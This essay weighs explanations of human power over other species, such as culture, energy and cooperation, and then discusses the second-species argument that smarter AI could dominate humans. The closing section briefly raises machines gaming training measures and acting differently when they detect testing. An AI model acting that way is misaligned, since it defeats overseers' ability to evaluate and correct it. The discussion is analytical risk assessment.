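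The most ambitious attempt to build a self-sufficient ecosystem went badly. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona with its own farm, forest and miniature ocean. Microbes in the rich soil used up oxygen faster than the plants produced it, and the concrete absorbed carbon dioxide that the plants could have turned back into oxygen. By early 1993 oxygen had fallen from 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent, and the managers had to pump more in. The pollinating insects died out, along with 19 of the 25 vertebrate species, while ants and cockroaches thrived. This was one small experiment, and a second attempt might have done better. But the designers had chosen nearly every plant and animal and still could not keep the system in balance for two years.

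Western (2001), in *Human-modified ecosystems and future evolution*, argues that humans owe their evolutionary success to simplifying ecosystems, but that the side effects now threaten people as well as other species. A wheat field is easier to control than a prairie because it contains fewer species. But the farmer still depends on soil microbes and on the insects that eat pests, and the methods that keep the field simple may harm both.

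### Whether better incentives would give people control

One reply is that people can control these effects but seldom have enough reason to do so, or fail to work together. The evidence on invasions gives this some support. Roy and colleagues report that 83 percent of countries have no national law specifically on invasive species and 45 percent invest nothing in managing them. Importers who profit from a new plant rarely pay for the damage it does.

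Regulation can slow the arrival of invasive species. Between 1959 and 2006, people discovered a new alien species in the Great Lakes of North America every seven months on average, and many had come in ballast water. Canada and the United States then required ships to manage their ballast water, and the rate at which new species became established fell by 85 percent, to about one every four years. The species that had already arrived, such as the zebra mussel, are still there.

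Companies also have little incentive to develop antibiotics. Patients take them for only a week or two, and doctors try to save new ones for infections that nothing else can cure, so a good antibiotic may earn its maker very little. Akankwatsa, in *Pharma pulls back as antimicrobial resistance threat grows*, describes how this discourages investment. The number of antibiotic projects at large companies fell from 92 in 2021 to 60 in 2026, according to Sabiiti's *Global Report Warns of Major Antibiotic Access Gaps in Africa* (2026).

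Naghavi and colleagues estimated that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a major group, would prevent about 11 million. Hospitals already know how to provide most of that care, so the obstacles are mainly money and organisation.

The phase-out of the insecticide DDT is one of the best cases for the reply. DDT builds up in predators, and it made the eggshells of birds of prey so thin that they broke in the nest. By 1963 only 417 pairs of bald eagles were known to nest in the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii. The government banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and by 2007 there were nearly 10,000 pairs. Legal protection from hunters and the release of young eagles also helped. Under a treaty that took effect in 2004, most countries agreed to stop using DDT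 except against insects that carry disease.

DDT was easier to give up than fossil fuels are because few companies made it, farmers could buy other insecticides, and a government could protect most of its country's birds without waiting for the rest of the world. But the ban did not undo all of DDT's effects. A mutation that protects mosquitoes from DDT also helps them survive pyrethroids, the insecticides on most bed nets, so mosquitoes were already partly resistant to pyrethroids before people began to rely on them.

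The reply is much weaker for rabbits and cane toads. Australia is a rich country with a single national government and no land borders. Its farmers had strong reasons to want the rabbits gone, and the country has spent more than a century trying to get rid of them. More money might have reduced the damage, but nobody has had a method that would remove either animal from the whole continent.

Denmark's ban on an antibiotic in animal feed shows that understanding how resistance persists can matter as much as farmers' compliance. In 1995 the government banned avoparcin, which farmers used to make animals grow faster, because it favoured bacteria that also resisted vancomycin, an important hospital antibiotic. The resistant share of gut bacteria tested from broiler chickens fell from about 73 percent in 1995 to about 6 percent in 2000. In pigs it hardly changed at first, although farmers had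 obeyed the ban. The pigs' bacteria carried the resistance gene close to one that protected them from tylosin, a drug that pig farmers were still using. Resistance in pigs fell only after farmers cut back on tylosin as well.

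## Where human power over other species comes from

There are four common explanations of human power over other species. Individual people may outwit other animals because they are much cleverer. People may owe their success to *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and technique that each generation learns from the last and improves, until no individual could have invented it all. They may be able to use more energy than any other animal. Or their power may come from their large numbers and their cooperation in states, companies and other institutions.

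Some of the disagreement arises because people are asking different questions. Some ask why humans build whaling fleets and chimpanzees don't, which a difference between the two species' minds could explain. Others ask why humans built factory ships in the twentieth century and not the twelfth. A difference in minds probably can't explain that, because human minds were much the same in both centuries.

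### The timing argument

By about 300,000 years ago, some people in Africa had brains about as large as those of people today. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, so people with brains this large have lived entirely by hunting and gathering for more than nine-tenths of their history. Human power grew fastest after 1800, about eight generations ago, which is too recent for natural selection to have changed the brain much. If the brain stayed roughly the same while human power grew enormously, a change in the brain cannot explain that growth.

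Maps of past land use show that people changed the land fastest in the twentieth century. Ellis, Klein Goldewijk and colleagues (2010), in *Anthropogenic transformation of the biomes, 1700 to 2000*, estimated that 95 percent of ice-free land was wild or only lightly used in 1700, compared with less than 45 percent in 2000. The land changed much less in the eighteenth century than in the nineteenth. Ellis's later maps show people on much of the land that this study counted as wild, but they also show that intensive use spread late.

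Population and energy use followed a similar course.

| Year | World population | Energy use per person (gigajoules a year) | Total energy use (billion gigajoules a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1.0 billion | 20 | 20 |
| 1900 | 1.65 billion | 27 | 45 |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | 41 | 100 |
| 2000 | 6.2 billion | 71 | 440 |
| 2023 | 8.1 billion | 81 | 660 |

These are rounded estimates of fuel and electricity use, and the early ones depend on the energy historian Vaclav Smil's reconstruction of how much wood people burned. For comparison, the food one person eats in a year contains about 4 gigajoules. Total energy use grew about 33-fold between 1800 and 2023, because there were eight times as many people and each used four times as much. Energy use per person varies widely around the world average, and the average American uses about 280 gigajoules a year.

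The human population rose from about 4 million at the start of farming to 1 billion in 1800, doubling about every 1,500 years on average. Since 1800 it has doubled about every 75 years.

Ice age hunters settled everywhere from Australia to the Arctic and probably wiped out most of the largest land animals, while chimpanzees have never spread beyond tropical Africa. This contradicts a claim by the writer David Chapman, quoted in the online forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. The claim may be true of the earliest people. The ice age hunters had fire, clothing and good spears, so culture could explain their success.

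The long delay before farming may also have had causes outside brains and culture. The ice age climate was cold, dry and unstable, and the air contained less of the carbon dioxide that plants need. People in several parts of the world began farming independently within a few thousand years of the end of the ice age, which suggests that farming had been very difficult before. The brain may also have changed somewhat. In 2018 Simon Neubauer and colleagues found from fossil skulls that its shape kept changing and reached the present range only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, though nobody knows how that affected the way people thought.

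The timing argument shows that large brains were not enough to give people their present power, but they could still have been necessary for it, even if the brain had not changed at all. In the same way, the oxygen in a kitchen doesn't explain why a fire started on a particular day, but the fire could not have burned without it.

### What clever people cannot work out alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the best-known case for cumulative culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Some of his evidence comes from European explorers who had to survive where local people lived well. If human success came mainly from individual intelligence, the explorers should have been able to work out how to live there too.

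In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people made flour from nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and prepared it in a way that reduced the danger. The explorers ate nardoo without following all the steps and grew steadily weaker. Burke and Wills died, probably from starvation and vitamin deficiency combined, while King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* points out that neither advanced technology nor long exposure to the desert had helped the expedition.

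In 1846, ice trapped the ships of John Franklin's Arctic expedition near King William Island, in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. Most of the expedition's 129 men were still alive then, but none came home. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island starting in 1903, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and left with his whole crew alive. The comparison is imperfect because Amundsen had only six companions, and the island might not have fed Franklin's crew even if they had hunted as well as the Inuit.

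Some castaways managed well alone. Alexander Selkirk lived on a Pacific island for more than four years from 1704, but he had a musket, a hatchet, a mild climate and goats left by earlier sailors. The explorers' deaths show that intelligent adults cannot quickly reinvent what a local culture knows. The deaths are weaker evidence about how people first acquired that knowledge, since generations of intelligent people may have worked it out a little at a time.

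People can also benefit from knowledge that none of them fully understands. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which people remove by soaking and toasting the root. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* cites Henrich's point that even amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over time. A sensible cook could therefore skip a tedious step, notice nothing wrong, and fall ill much later, so people do better here by following custom than by relying on their own judgement.

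The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a 2019 experiment that isolated this effect. Maxime Derex and colleagues asked volunteers to adjust weights on a wheel so that it rolled down a track faster. Each volunteer started with the settings that the previous one had left. The wheels got faster over five successive volunteers, but the later ones understood the physics no better than the first. The encyclopedia notes that this does not rule out a role for reasoning. The wheel was also far simpler than most technology.

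### Comparing children with apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests involved physical problems, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or using a stick to reach one, and others involved social ones, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do.

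| | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% correct | 74% correct |
| Chimpanzees | 68% correct | 33–36% correct |
| Orangutans | 59% correct | 33–36% correct |

The children did better than the chimpanzees on the social tests but not on the physical ones, where the chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using a stick. This suggests that humans are not simply more intelligent in every way. Herrmann and colleagues argue that children have an early talent for learning from others, which gives them access to the rest of their culture's knowledge.

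The equal scores do not show that humans and chimpanzees are equally intelligent as individuals. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers whose brains were still growing. Human adults would do far better, but the study cannot show how much of that improvement comes from teaching and how much from brain maturation. The apes were also at a disadvantage on the social tests, because they had to read the gestures of another species.

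Supporters of Henrich's view sometimes add that chimpanzees have better working memory than people, as one participant does in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. The claim comes mainly from a task in which numbers flash briefly on a screen. People who practise the task can match the chimpanzees, so it is poor evidence that chimpanzees have better working memory.

### Whether small populations lose their skills

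Populations can also lose skills and tools they have built up through cumulative culture. Tasmania is the best-known example. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas later cut them off. By the eighteenth century there were about 4,000 Tasmanians, according to Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012), and they had much simpler tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that their ancestors made bone tools and ate fish but later stopped doing both.

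Henrich proposed in 2004 that the Tasmanians had become too few to keep difficult skills. In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or insight, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. The average skill changes in each generation by

β × (ln N + 0.577) − α

In the model, whether a skill improves depends on how many people learn from one another, how far a typical learner falls short of the best person, and how much learners vary. If the shortfall is 9 times the variation, the skill improves only in groups of more than about 4,550 people, so a group of 4,000 would slowly lose it. If the skill is easier and the shortfall is only 5 times the variation, about 80 people are enough. The model therefore predicts that a small, isolated population will lose its hardest techniques while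 keeping simpler ones.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected this account of the archaeological record in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They concluded that the Tasmanian evidence contradicts the models, according to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016). The losses may have other causes. Some archaeologists think Tasmanians used bone points to make fitted clothing and needed less of it once the ice age ended. Tasmanians also adopted new technology, including bark canoes that took them to offshore islands.

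Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the relevant number is how many people share information, which a census may not show. They also cited laboratory experiments, including one in which volunteers learned to draw an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game. Larger groups were better at preserving the net. Vaesen and colleagues answered that they had denied only that population size explained the archaeological record, not that it could matter.

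Both sides can therefore accept that larger, better-connected groups sometimes keep skills more easily. But if only the number of people sharing information matters, and archaeologists cannot measure it, the theory is very hard to test on the distant past. The Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better example than the Tasmanians because the events are recent. After an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older people, the group stopped making kayaks and bows. They learned to make them again in the 1860s, when Inuit from Baffin Island joined them. Kayaks would have been useful to them throughout, so a change in needs does not explain the loss.

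### What chimpanzees and bumblebees learned from others

Two experiments published in March 2024 tested a view many researchers used to hold, that only humans could learn from others what they could not work out for themselves.

In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) placed a peanut dispenser in each of two chimpanzee enclosures at a Zambian sanctuary. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball inside and push the drawer back. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months, although both groups broke the lid off once and ate the peanuts inside. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the method, each after watching at least nine successful attempts.

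Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built boxes that a bee could open only by pushing aside a blue tab and then a red one. Bees in three colonies had access to the boxes for 12 or 24 days, and none opened one. To train bees to push the blue tab, the researchers had to add a temporary sugar reward for that step. But 5 of 15 untrained bees learned both steps by foraging alongside a trained bee, without getting a reward for the first step.

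These results weaken the claim that this kind of learning is unique to humans, although neither experiment rules out that an animal could find the solution alone. Bridges and colleagues accept that one bee in a million might open the box alone. Their bees may also have learned by closely following the trained bee and making the same movements, without understanding what it was doing. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also leave open whether the chimpanzees copied the method or learned only which objects and places mattered. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four other chimpanzees failed to learn stone-tool making from human demonstrations.

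In both experiments, humans invented the solution, and no animal developed it into a more complicated technique. Some evidence suggests that animals can improve on what others do. Bridges and colleagues report that pigeons find shorter routes home when researchers keep replacing one bird in a pair with a newcomer. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture in non-human animals* describes bighorn sheep that people moved to new areas. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over generations they got better at following fresh grass uphill in spring.

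Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, think human culture is special because it has no obvious limit on the kinds of things it can produce, not because it accumulates. Pigeons can improve their homing routes, but a route cannot become shorter than a straight line, and better homing does not lead the birds to a new kind of activity. People who learned to harden clay in a fire could go on to make pots, bricks and kilns, and use hotter kilns to smelt metal. This account fits the animal evidence better than the older claim that only human culture accumulates, but "open-ended" partly describes what needs explaining. Morgan and Feldman also propose a mental basis for open-endedness, which researchers still have to test.

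### Why some difference in minds was necessary

No other species has built a culture like this, and defenders of the intelligence explanation attribute the difference partly to the human mind. *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* summarises one version, the "cognitive niche", in which humans succeed mainly by thinking up solutions to new problems.

Raising a chimpanzee in a human home tests whether culture alone accounts for the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. Gua learned to use a spoon and obey simple commands sooner than the boy did, but in nine months she never learned to say a word. Later researchers taught other apes more than a hundred signs each, so the shape of an ape's throat only partly explains why Gua never spoke. Even those apes could not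 take part in human culture as an ordinary child does. These results are very hard to reconcile with the claim, made by a participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, that the individual intelligence of humans and chimpanzees is virtually the same.

The original post in that discussion makes a better point against explaining power by intelligence alone. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees do not control the forest they share. Greater intelligence can still help one species greatly affect another. At Ngogo in Uganda, red colobus monkeys declined by nearly 90 percent over about three decades, mainly because chimpanzees hunted them. But nothing suggests that power over other species rises in proportion to intelligence.

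Intelligence and culture probably also shaped each other. Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes and use about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. *Through Time and Across Traits* describes the "expensive tissue" hypothesis, in which a richer diet let human ancestors evolve smaller guts, and the energy this saved helped to feed a larger brain. If they got that diet partly by cutting and cooking food, then techniques learned from earlier generations helped to support the brains that later improved those techniques. Intelligence would then have continued to evolve after culture began.

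### Energy and organised numbers

People could do much more to other species after 1800 largely because they had more energy at their disposal. A labourer can sustain about 75 watts of useful work through a day, while a 100-horsepower tractor delivers about 75,000 watts, as much as a thousand labourers. Chainsaws, trawlers and the factories that make nitrogen fertiliser also use far more power than a labourer can supply. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal England burned in 1850 with firewood would have required more woodland than the country's entire area.

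Coal, however, was in the ground long before humans existed. People could use it on this scale only after they had learned to drain deep mines, cast accurate iron cylinders and build engines, mostly by improving earlier techniques. But without fossil fuels, the same inventors might have built clever machines and had too little fuel to run many of them.

More energy also increases human influence on other species much more reliably than human control over them. A larger engine lets a trawler catch more cod, but it doesn't help the cod recover from overfishing.

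Harari argues in *Sapiens* that humans get their power from their ability to cooperate flexibly in large numbers, including with strangers. Large numbers alone are not enough. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, and many of them cooperate very well, but a colony cannot deliberately change how it works the way people can. *Trust and Cooperation* links the rapid social changes of the past 10,000 years partly to wider cooperation, and attributes their speed to cultural evolution, which can act much faster than genetic change.

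Rice farming in Bali shows how institutions can give people control that individuals lack. Farmers coordinate their planting through a network of water temples. When neighbouring fields lie fallow together, rats and insects have nowhere to feed, so their numbers fall. A farmer who left a field empty alone would achieve very little. In the 1970s officials encouraged farmers to plant as often as they could, which disrupted this cooperation. Pests multiplied despite modern rice and chemicals, water ran short, and many farmers returned to the temple schedule.

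Some kinds of social organisation are much older than farming. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that hunter-gatherers developed their capacity for culture within an unusual social network. They lived with unrelated people and often moved between camps, so good ideas could spread far. If they are right, social organisation was one of the conditions that allowed cumulative culture to develop, and culture later improved that organisation.

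### How societies reshape land and land reshapes societies

The ecologist Erle Ellis, who led the land-use mapping, tried to combine these explanations in *Ecology in an anthropogenic biosphere* (2015). Biologists use the term *niche construction* when organisms change their surroundings in ways that affect their own evolution, as when beavers build a dam and their descendants live in the pond. Ellis applies the idea to whole societies. People inherit fields, tools and rules as well as genes, and the land that earlier generations changed affects which ways of life can succeed on it.

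When a village digs an irrigation canal, for example, it grows more grain and more children survive. The larger population depends on the canal, so the villagers have to keep it clear and settle disputes over water. Villages that do this well grow, and their neighbours may copy them or lose land to them. After several generations, people inherit the canal, the crop and the water officials together, and giving up any of them would cause great hardship. The valley's wild plants and animals have lost most of their habitat, although nobody set out to remove them.

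In Ellis's account, societies tend to use land more intensively over time because each round of change supports more people and requires more cooperation. Ellis includes a later stage in which machines running on fossil energy replaced much of the work of people and animals. This account helps explain why human influence could keep growing without a change in the brain or a plan for the planet. It also fits the history of cereals, since farmers became tied to their fields as they changed the plants.

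The theory explains less well when and where changes happen. It does not by itself explain why coal-powered industry began in Britain in the eighteenth century and not in China several centuries earlier, when Chinese ironworkers already burned coal. Some societies also abandoned their fields or lived for thousands of years without using the land more intensively. Because almost everything in the theory affects everything else, people can make it fit many histories after the fact. It is more useful for describing how the causes reinforce one another than for predicting which society will change next.

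### Which explanations compete

Most of the four explanations describe stages of one causal chain. Humans were unusually good at learning from others and inventing things, so knowledge could accumulate. Farming and other techniques then supported more people, who developed larger institutions, and some societies eventually learned to use fossil fuels. The later stages also strengthened the earlier ones. For example, cheap energy freed many people from farm work to become engineers or vaccine researchers. None of this was inevitable, since it also depended on a stable climate and accessible coal.

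The explanations do compete if someone claims that one is enough on its own. The timing argument and the cases of stranded explorers count strongly against the claim that individual intelligence is enough, and the apes raised in human homes count against the claim that culture alone separates humans from chimpanzees. Researchers still disagree about how much technology improves through reasoning rather than through copying whatever works, and about how much population size explains the gain or loss of skills.

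The most important stage also depends on the kind of power in question. Human influence has grown since 1800 mainly because there are more people and they use more energy. Hunters were probably decisive in the extinction of mammoths without large populations or fossil fuels, though they needed weapons and skills that no one person had invented. Control depends more on knowledge and institutions. Pakistan has the vaccines that other countries used to eliminate polio, but its vaccinators are missing children in Bannu, and more energy would do little to help reach them.

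## Whether machines could stand to humans as humans stand to animals

Some researchers argue that if humans decide what happens to animals because humans are more intelligent, then artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses human intelligence might one day decide what happens to humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the summary in Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and human fate would depend in the same way on a machine with much greater general intelligence.

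The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the *gorilla problem*. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes Russell's definition, which is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines of substantially greater intelligence. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls it the *second species argument*, because humans might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The argument has four premises:

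1. Humans decide what becomes of other species.
2. They can do this because they are more intelligent.
3. Machines may become more intelligent than humans.
4. No difference between the two cases would stop machines from gaining the same power over humans.

If all four are true, what becomes of humans may one day depend on machines.

Some versions of the argument reach a stronger conclusion. In the version that AI Impacts sets out, humans lose control over the future, and the future loses most of its value. This conclusion requires further claims about the machines' goals. Ngo adds that machines will pursue long-term, large-scale goals of their own, and that these goals will conflict with human ones by default, because human desires are complicated and people lack adequate tools for shaping a machine's goals. The comparison with gorillas provides no evidence for either claim. At most, it supports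 the conclusion that machines could be decisive for humans.

### How far human power over other species extends

Gorillas, for example, depend on human decisions. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, poaching and farming had reduced mountain gorillas to about 250 by 1981. Rangers, vets and income from tourism then helped them recover to about 600 by 2016. The gorillas did very little to cause either change. But people cannot always protect gorillas when they want to. In 2002 and 2003, Ebola killed an estimated 5,000 western gorillas around one sanctuary in the Republic of the Congo.

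Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that human control over other species still has limits. The campaigns against fire ants, coyotes and polio show that those limits are considerable. AI Impacts bases its version of the analogy on conflicts over land, where humans usually get their way. That is true of forests that farmers want to clear, but much less so of a house that rats have moved into.

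If machines had this kind of power, the danger to humans would therefore depend on which species humans resemble. Humans breed slowly, like gorillas and mammoths, and slow breeders are the easiest to wipe out. But only a few hundred thousand gorillas remain, in a small number of African forests, while eight billion people live almost everywhere. People can also recognise a threat and organise against it, which no pest can do. Humans might still be harder to manage than gorillas, even for a machine with as much power as humans have now.

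### Whether smarter animals usually rule

Carlsmith calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight", partly because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and moths. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds that smarter animals do not consistently wipe out the less intelligent ones that threaten them, and that the smartest species in an area does not usually control the others.

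Humans are the only known case of a species that became dominant through anything like intelligence, and one case is a weak basis for a rule. The poster suggests that humans crossed a divide that other animals have not, and that there may or may not be another between humans and machines. This seems the right reading of the animal evidence, which doesn't show how much a machine would gain from an advantage over people.

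The argument also depends on what "intelligence" means. If it means the ability to achieve goals in many different situations, then human power follows from human intelligence almost by definition. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. A narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts, avoids that problem but makes it doubtful that intelligence explains human power. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, yet it has no power.

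Carlsmith uses "intelligence" for a loose group of abilities, including planning, learning, communicating and remembering, which he says people use together with the culture and technology they inherit. This definition fits the evidence on stranded explorers and home-raised apes better than raw problem-solving does. However, the argument must then apply the same definition to machines, so a machine that beat people at mathematics would still have to match their ability to learn from one another and work together.

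Patel argues that power among people comes more from authority and trust than from cleverness. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although Britain gained a lot of power from having many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete others in ordinary ways, and thinks this more likely than a single machine outwitting everyone.

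Comparisons among people may not show how people would compare with machines, because people differ so little from one another. Height poorly predicts which professional basketball players score the most, since nearly all of them are tall, but a team of average-sized adults would still lose to them. Intelligence could likewise matter little among politicians but a great deal between species. A reader of Patel's essay also objects that thousands of nearly identical copies of a machine might cooperate without a leader they all trusted. The copies would still have to get people to obey them or find a way to do without people.

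### When the cleverer side does not win

Another participant in the forum discussion thinks people expect the smarter side to win because they are thinking of games like chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In many real conflicts, both sides lose badly if they fight. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a model of such conflicts, the Hawk–Dove game, to explain why animals such as stags often give way to a rival without fighting.

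In the model, two equally strong animals meet over something worth V. A hawk always fights. A dove gives way to a hawk and splits the prize with another dove. When two hawks fight, one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury that costs C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. A hawk gets V from a dove, and the dove gets nothing. If p is the share of hawks in the population, a typical hawk gets p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V from each meeting, and a typical dove gets (1 − p)V/2. The two do equally well when

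p = V/C

In the hawk-dove game, if the prize is worth 2 points and an injury takes away 10, the population settles at 20 percent hawks, and most meetings end without a fight. Intelligence can be a handicap in such a conflict. If two drivers speed towards each other and one has visibly thrown away the steering wheel, a sensible opponent has to swerve to avoid a crash, and so loses.

The restraint disappears if the prize is worth more than the harm an injury would do, because hawks then do better than doves however many hawks there are. Gorillas are in roughly this position with humans, since they can impose almost no losses on people who clear a forest. In the model, the weaker side has some protection only while it can still do serious damage. Between humans and machines, that ability would depend on practical matters such as who could switch off the electricity.

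### Whether the human leap can happen twice

Carlsmith gives physical reasons to think that machines could become more intelligent than people. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run about two billion cycles in that time. Signals in the brain travel at most a few hundred metres a second, roughly a million times slower than light in an optical cable. Human brains are therefore far from any physical limit, but these figures can't be used to estimate how fast a machine could think, because one cycle of a chip does much less than one cell firing in a brain, and a single step of reasoning may take a machine trillions of operations.

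Machines have already surpassed people at several games and at predicting protein structures, as Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Bales writes that progress could speed up because AI tools can help researchers build better AI tools and profitable systems can attract more money for research. Diminishing returns could weaken both effects. Some philosophers think that a machine with general intelligence is impossible, but Bales considers the question open because nobody understands general intelligence well enough to settle it.

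In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding accepts that machines may improve a great deal but denies that they could leave humans as far behind as humans left chimpanzees. Vinding argues that humans owe their lead to two steps, from no symbolic language to an advanced one, and from no cumulative technology to technology that improves from generation to generation. Each was a step from zero to one, which can happen only once. For example, physics took people from being unable to predict the motion of the planets to predicting it accurately, which leaves room for only slight improvement. Likewise, humans once used only the energy in their food and now use hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A machine civilisation might use far more, but in Vinding's view it would only be extending what humans already do.

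Vinding infers that humans would be less helpless before a smarter machine than a chimpanzee is before a parliament. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, similarly argues that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People can think abstractly, and their sciences of computation, economics and evolution would apply to other minds too. This is a good reason to doubt that machines would be incomprehensible. But people might understand a machine and still be unable to compete with it, just as a chess beginner can know the rules and exactly what a grandmaster is trying to do and still lose every game.

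Chess also supplies Vinding's evidence that the range of human ability is wide. Players' strength is usually expressed as an Elo rating, from which one can calculate the score that a player should expect against a stronger opponent:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

Chess ratings predict a player's expected score from the difference between the two players' ratings, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. Early beginners are rated around 300, and Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882, the highest rating of any human. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3,600, which puts Carlsen much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. Computers took more than forty years to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997, so programmers had a long time to watch them approach that level.

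But Vinding's figures show that a short distance on the scale can be decisive. Rated 718 points lower, Carlsen should expect to score about 1.6 points in 100 games. A machine could beat people nearly every time without being as far above them as they are above chimpanzees. It is hard to say how often this happens outside chess, since few real contests have fixed rules and no luck.

### Speed, copying and shared knowledge

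Several participants in the forum discussion think that machines could gain a large lead without any new kind of step. One asks readers to imagine being awake for only one day each month while everyone else lives normally. A year would pass in 12 waking days, and the sleeper would soon be unable to keep up. People would be in the same position if machines worked 30 times as fast as they do and made up enough of the world to change it at that speed.

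Machines would also multiply faster than humans. Each human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, and the human population takes decades to double. Once a company has trained one machine, it can copy it in minutes and make as many copies as it can get computers to run. If larger and better-connected groups are better at keeping and improving skills, as Henrich argues, millions of copies that could all learn from one another would have a considerable advantage.

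Machines would not have to build up a culture from nothing either, because today's systems learn from more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. One participant notes that they also depend on this writing. The same program might have been of little use in 1950, when there was no internet to learn from. Machines therefore start with much of what humans know, but going beyond that knowledge may be harder for them than absorbing it.

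The original poster grants that machines would probably accumulate knowledge better than people do, but doubts that this matters as much as the difference between accumulating knowledge and hardly accumulating it. Human history suggests that being better at accumulating knowledge can matter a great deal. When the British settled Tasmania in 1803, both they and the Tasmanians had language and technology that improved over generations, so no leap like the one Vinding describes separated them. About thirty years later, war, disease and forced removal had reduced the Tasmanians from several thousand to a few hundred. Their descendants still live on the island. The British were not more intelligent, so the example also counts against the idea that such power must come from intelligence.

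By 2026 AI systems were very capable at some work, especially programming, but few had taken over whole jobs. Patel wrote in May that they were getting smarter mainly because developers trained them on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding, which Patel does not consider closely related to gaining power. Around the same time, the journalist Derek Thompson reported that employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose work had recently seemed easy to automate. Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI could not yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish, and that it still "cannot operate without supervision". This is a demanding test, since a system could do nine-tenths of a translator's work and still fail it. Thompson also described a large group of technologists and writers who expect rapid self-improvement once AI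 can write its own code, a prediction that current job market data cannot confirm or rule out.

### Humans build the machines

The most obvious difference from the gorilla case is that people design and train machines, whereas apes did nothing to steer human evolution. Carlsmith considers this difference more important than the doubts about intelligence. People choose what a system learns from, what it is rewarded for, and whether to release it. Bostrom likewise notes that humans have the advantage of moving first.

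But this gives people less control than it might seem to, because programmers train a modern system rather than write its behaviour line by line. They set up a network of billions of adjustable numbers, and a training program gradually changes those numbers to improve the system's score on a task. The finished network may do the task very well without anyone knowing how. Researchers can examine the numbers and test the system, but they cannot learn its aims by reading its code.

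Breeding is a closer comparison to training a machine than the evolution of apes is. Breeders reliably get more of the trait they select for, but they also get unintended effects, such as weak hearts in broiler chickens, because they select for a measurement instead of everything they want in a bird. Training could go wrong similarly if a machine scored well by behaving in ways people did not want. Developers can test a system thousands of times in a day, which makes training easier than breeding. But training could also be much harder, because a chicken cannot change its weight when it is measured, while a machine that could tell when people were testing it might behave differently at other times.

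Human evolution is a warning that a selection process can produce aims that differ from what it selects for. Natural selection favoured genes that left more descendants, but the people it produced use contraception. Carlsmith calls comparisons between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering" for this reason, although developers, unlike natural selection, can stop partway, look at the result and correct it.

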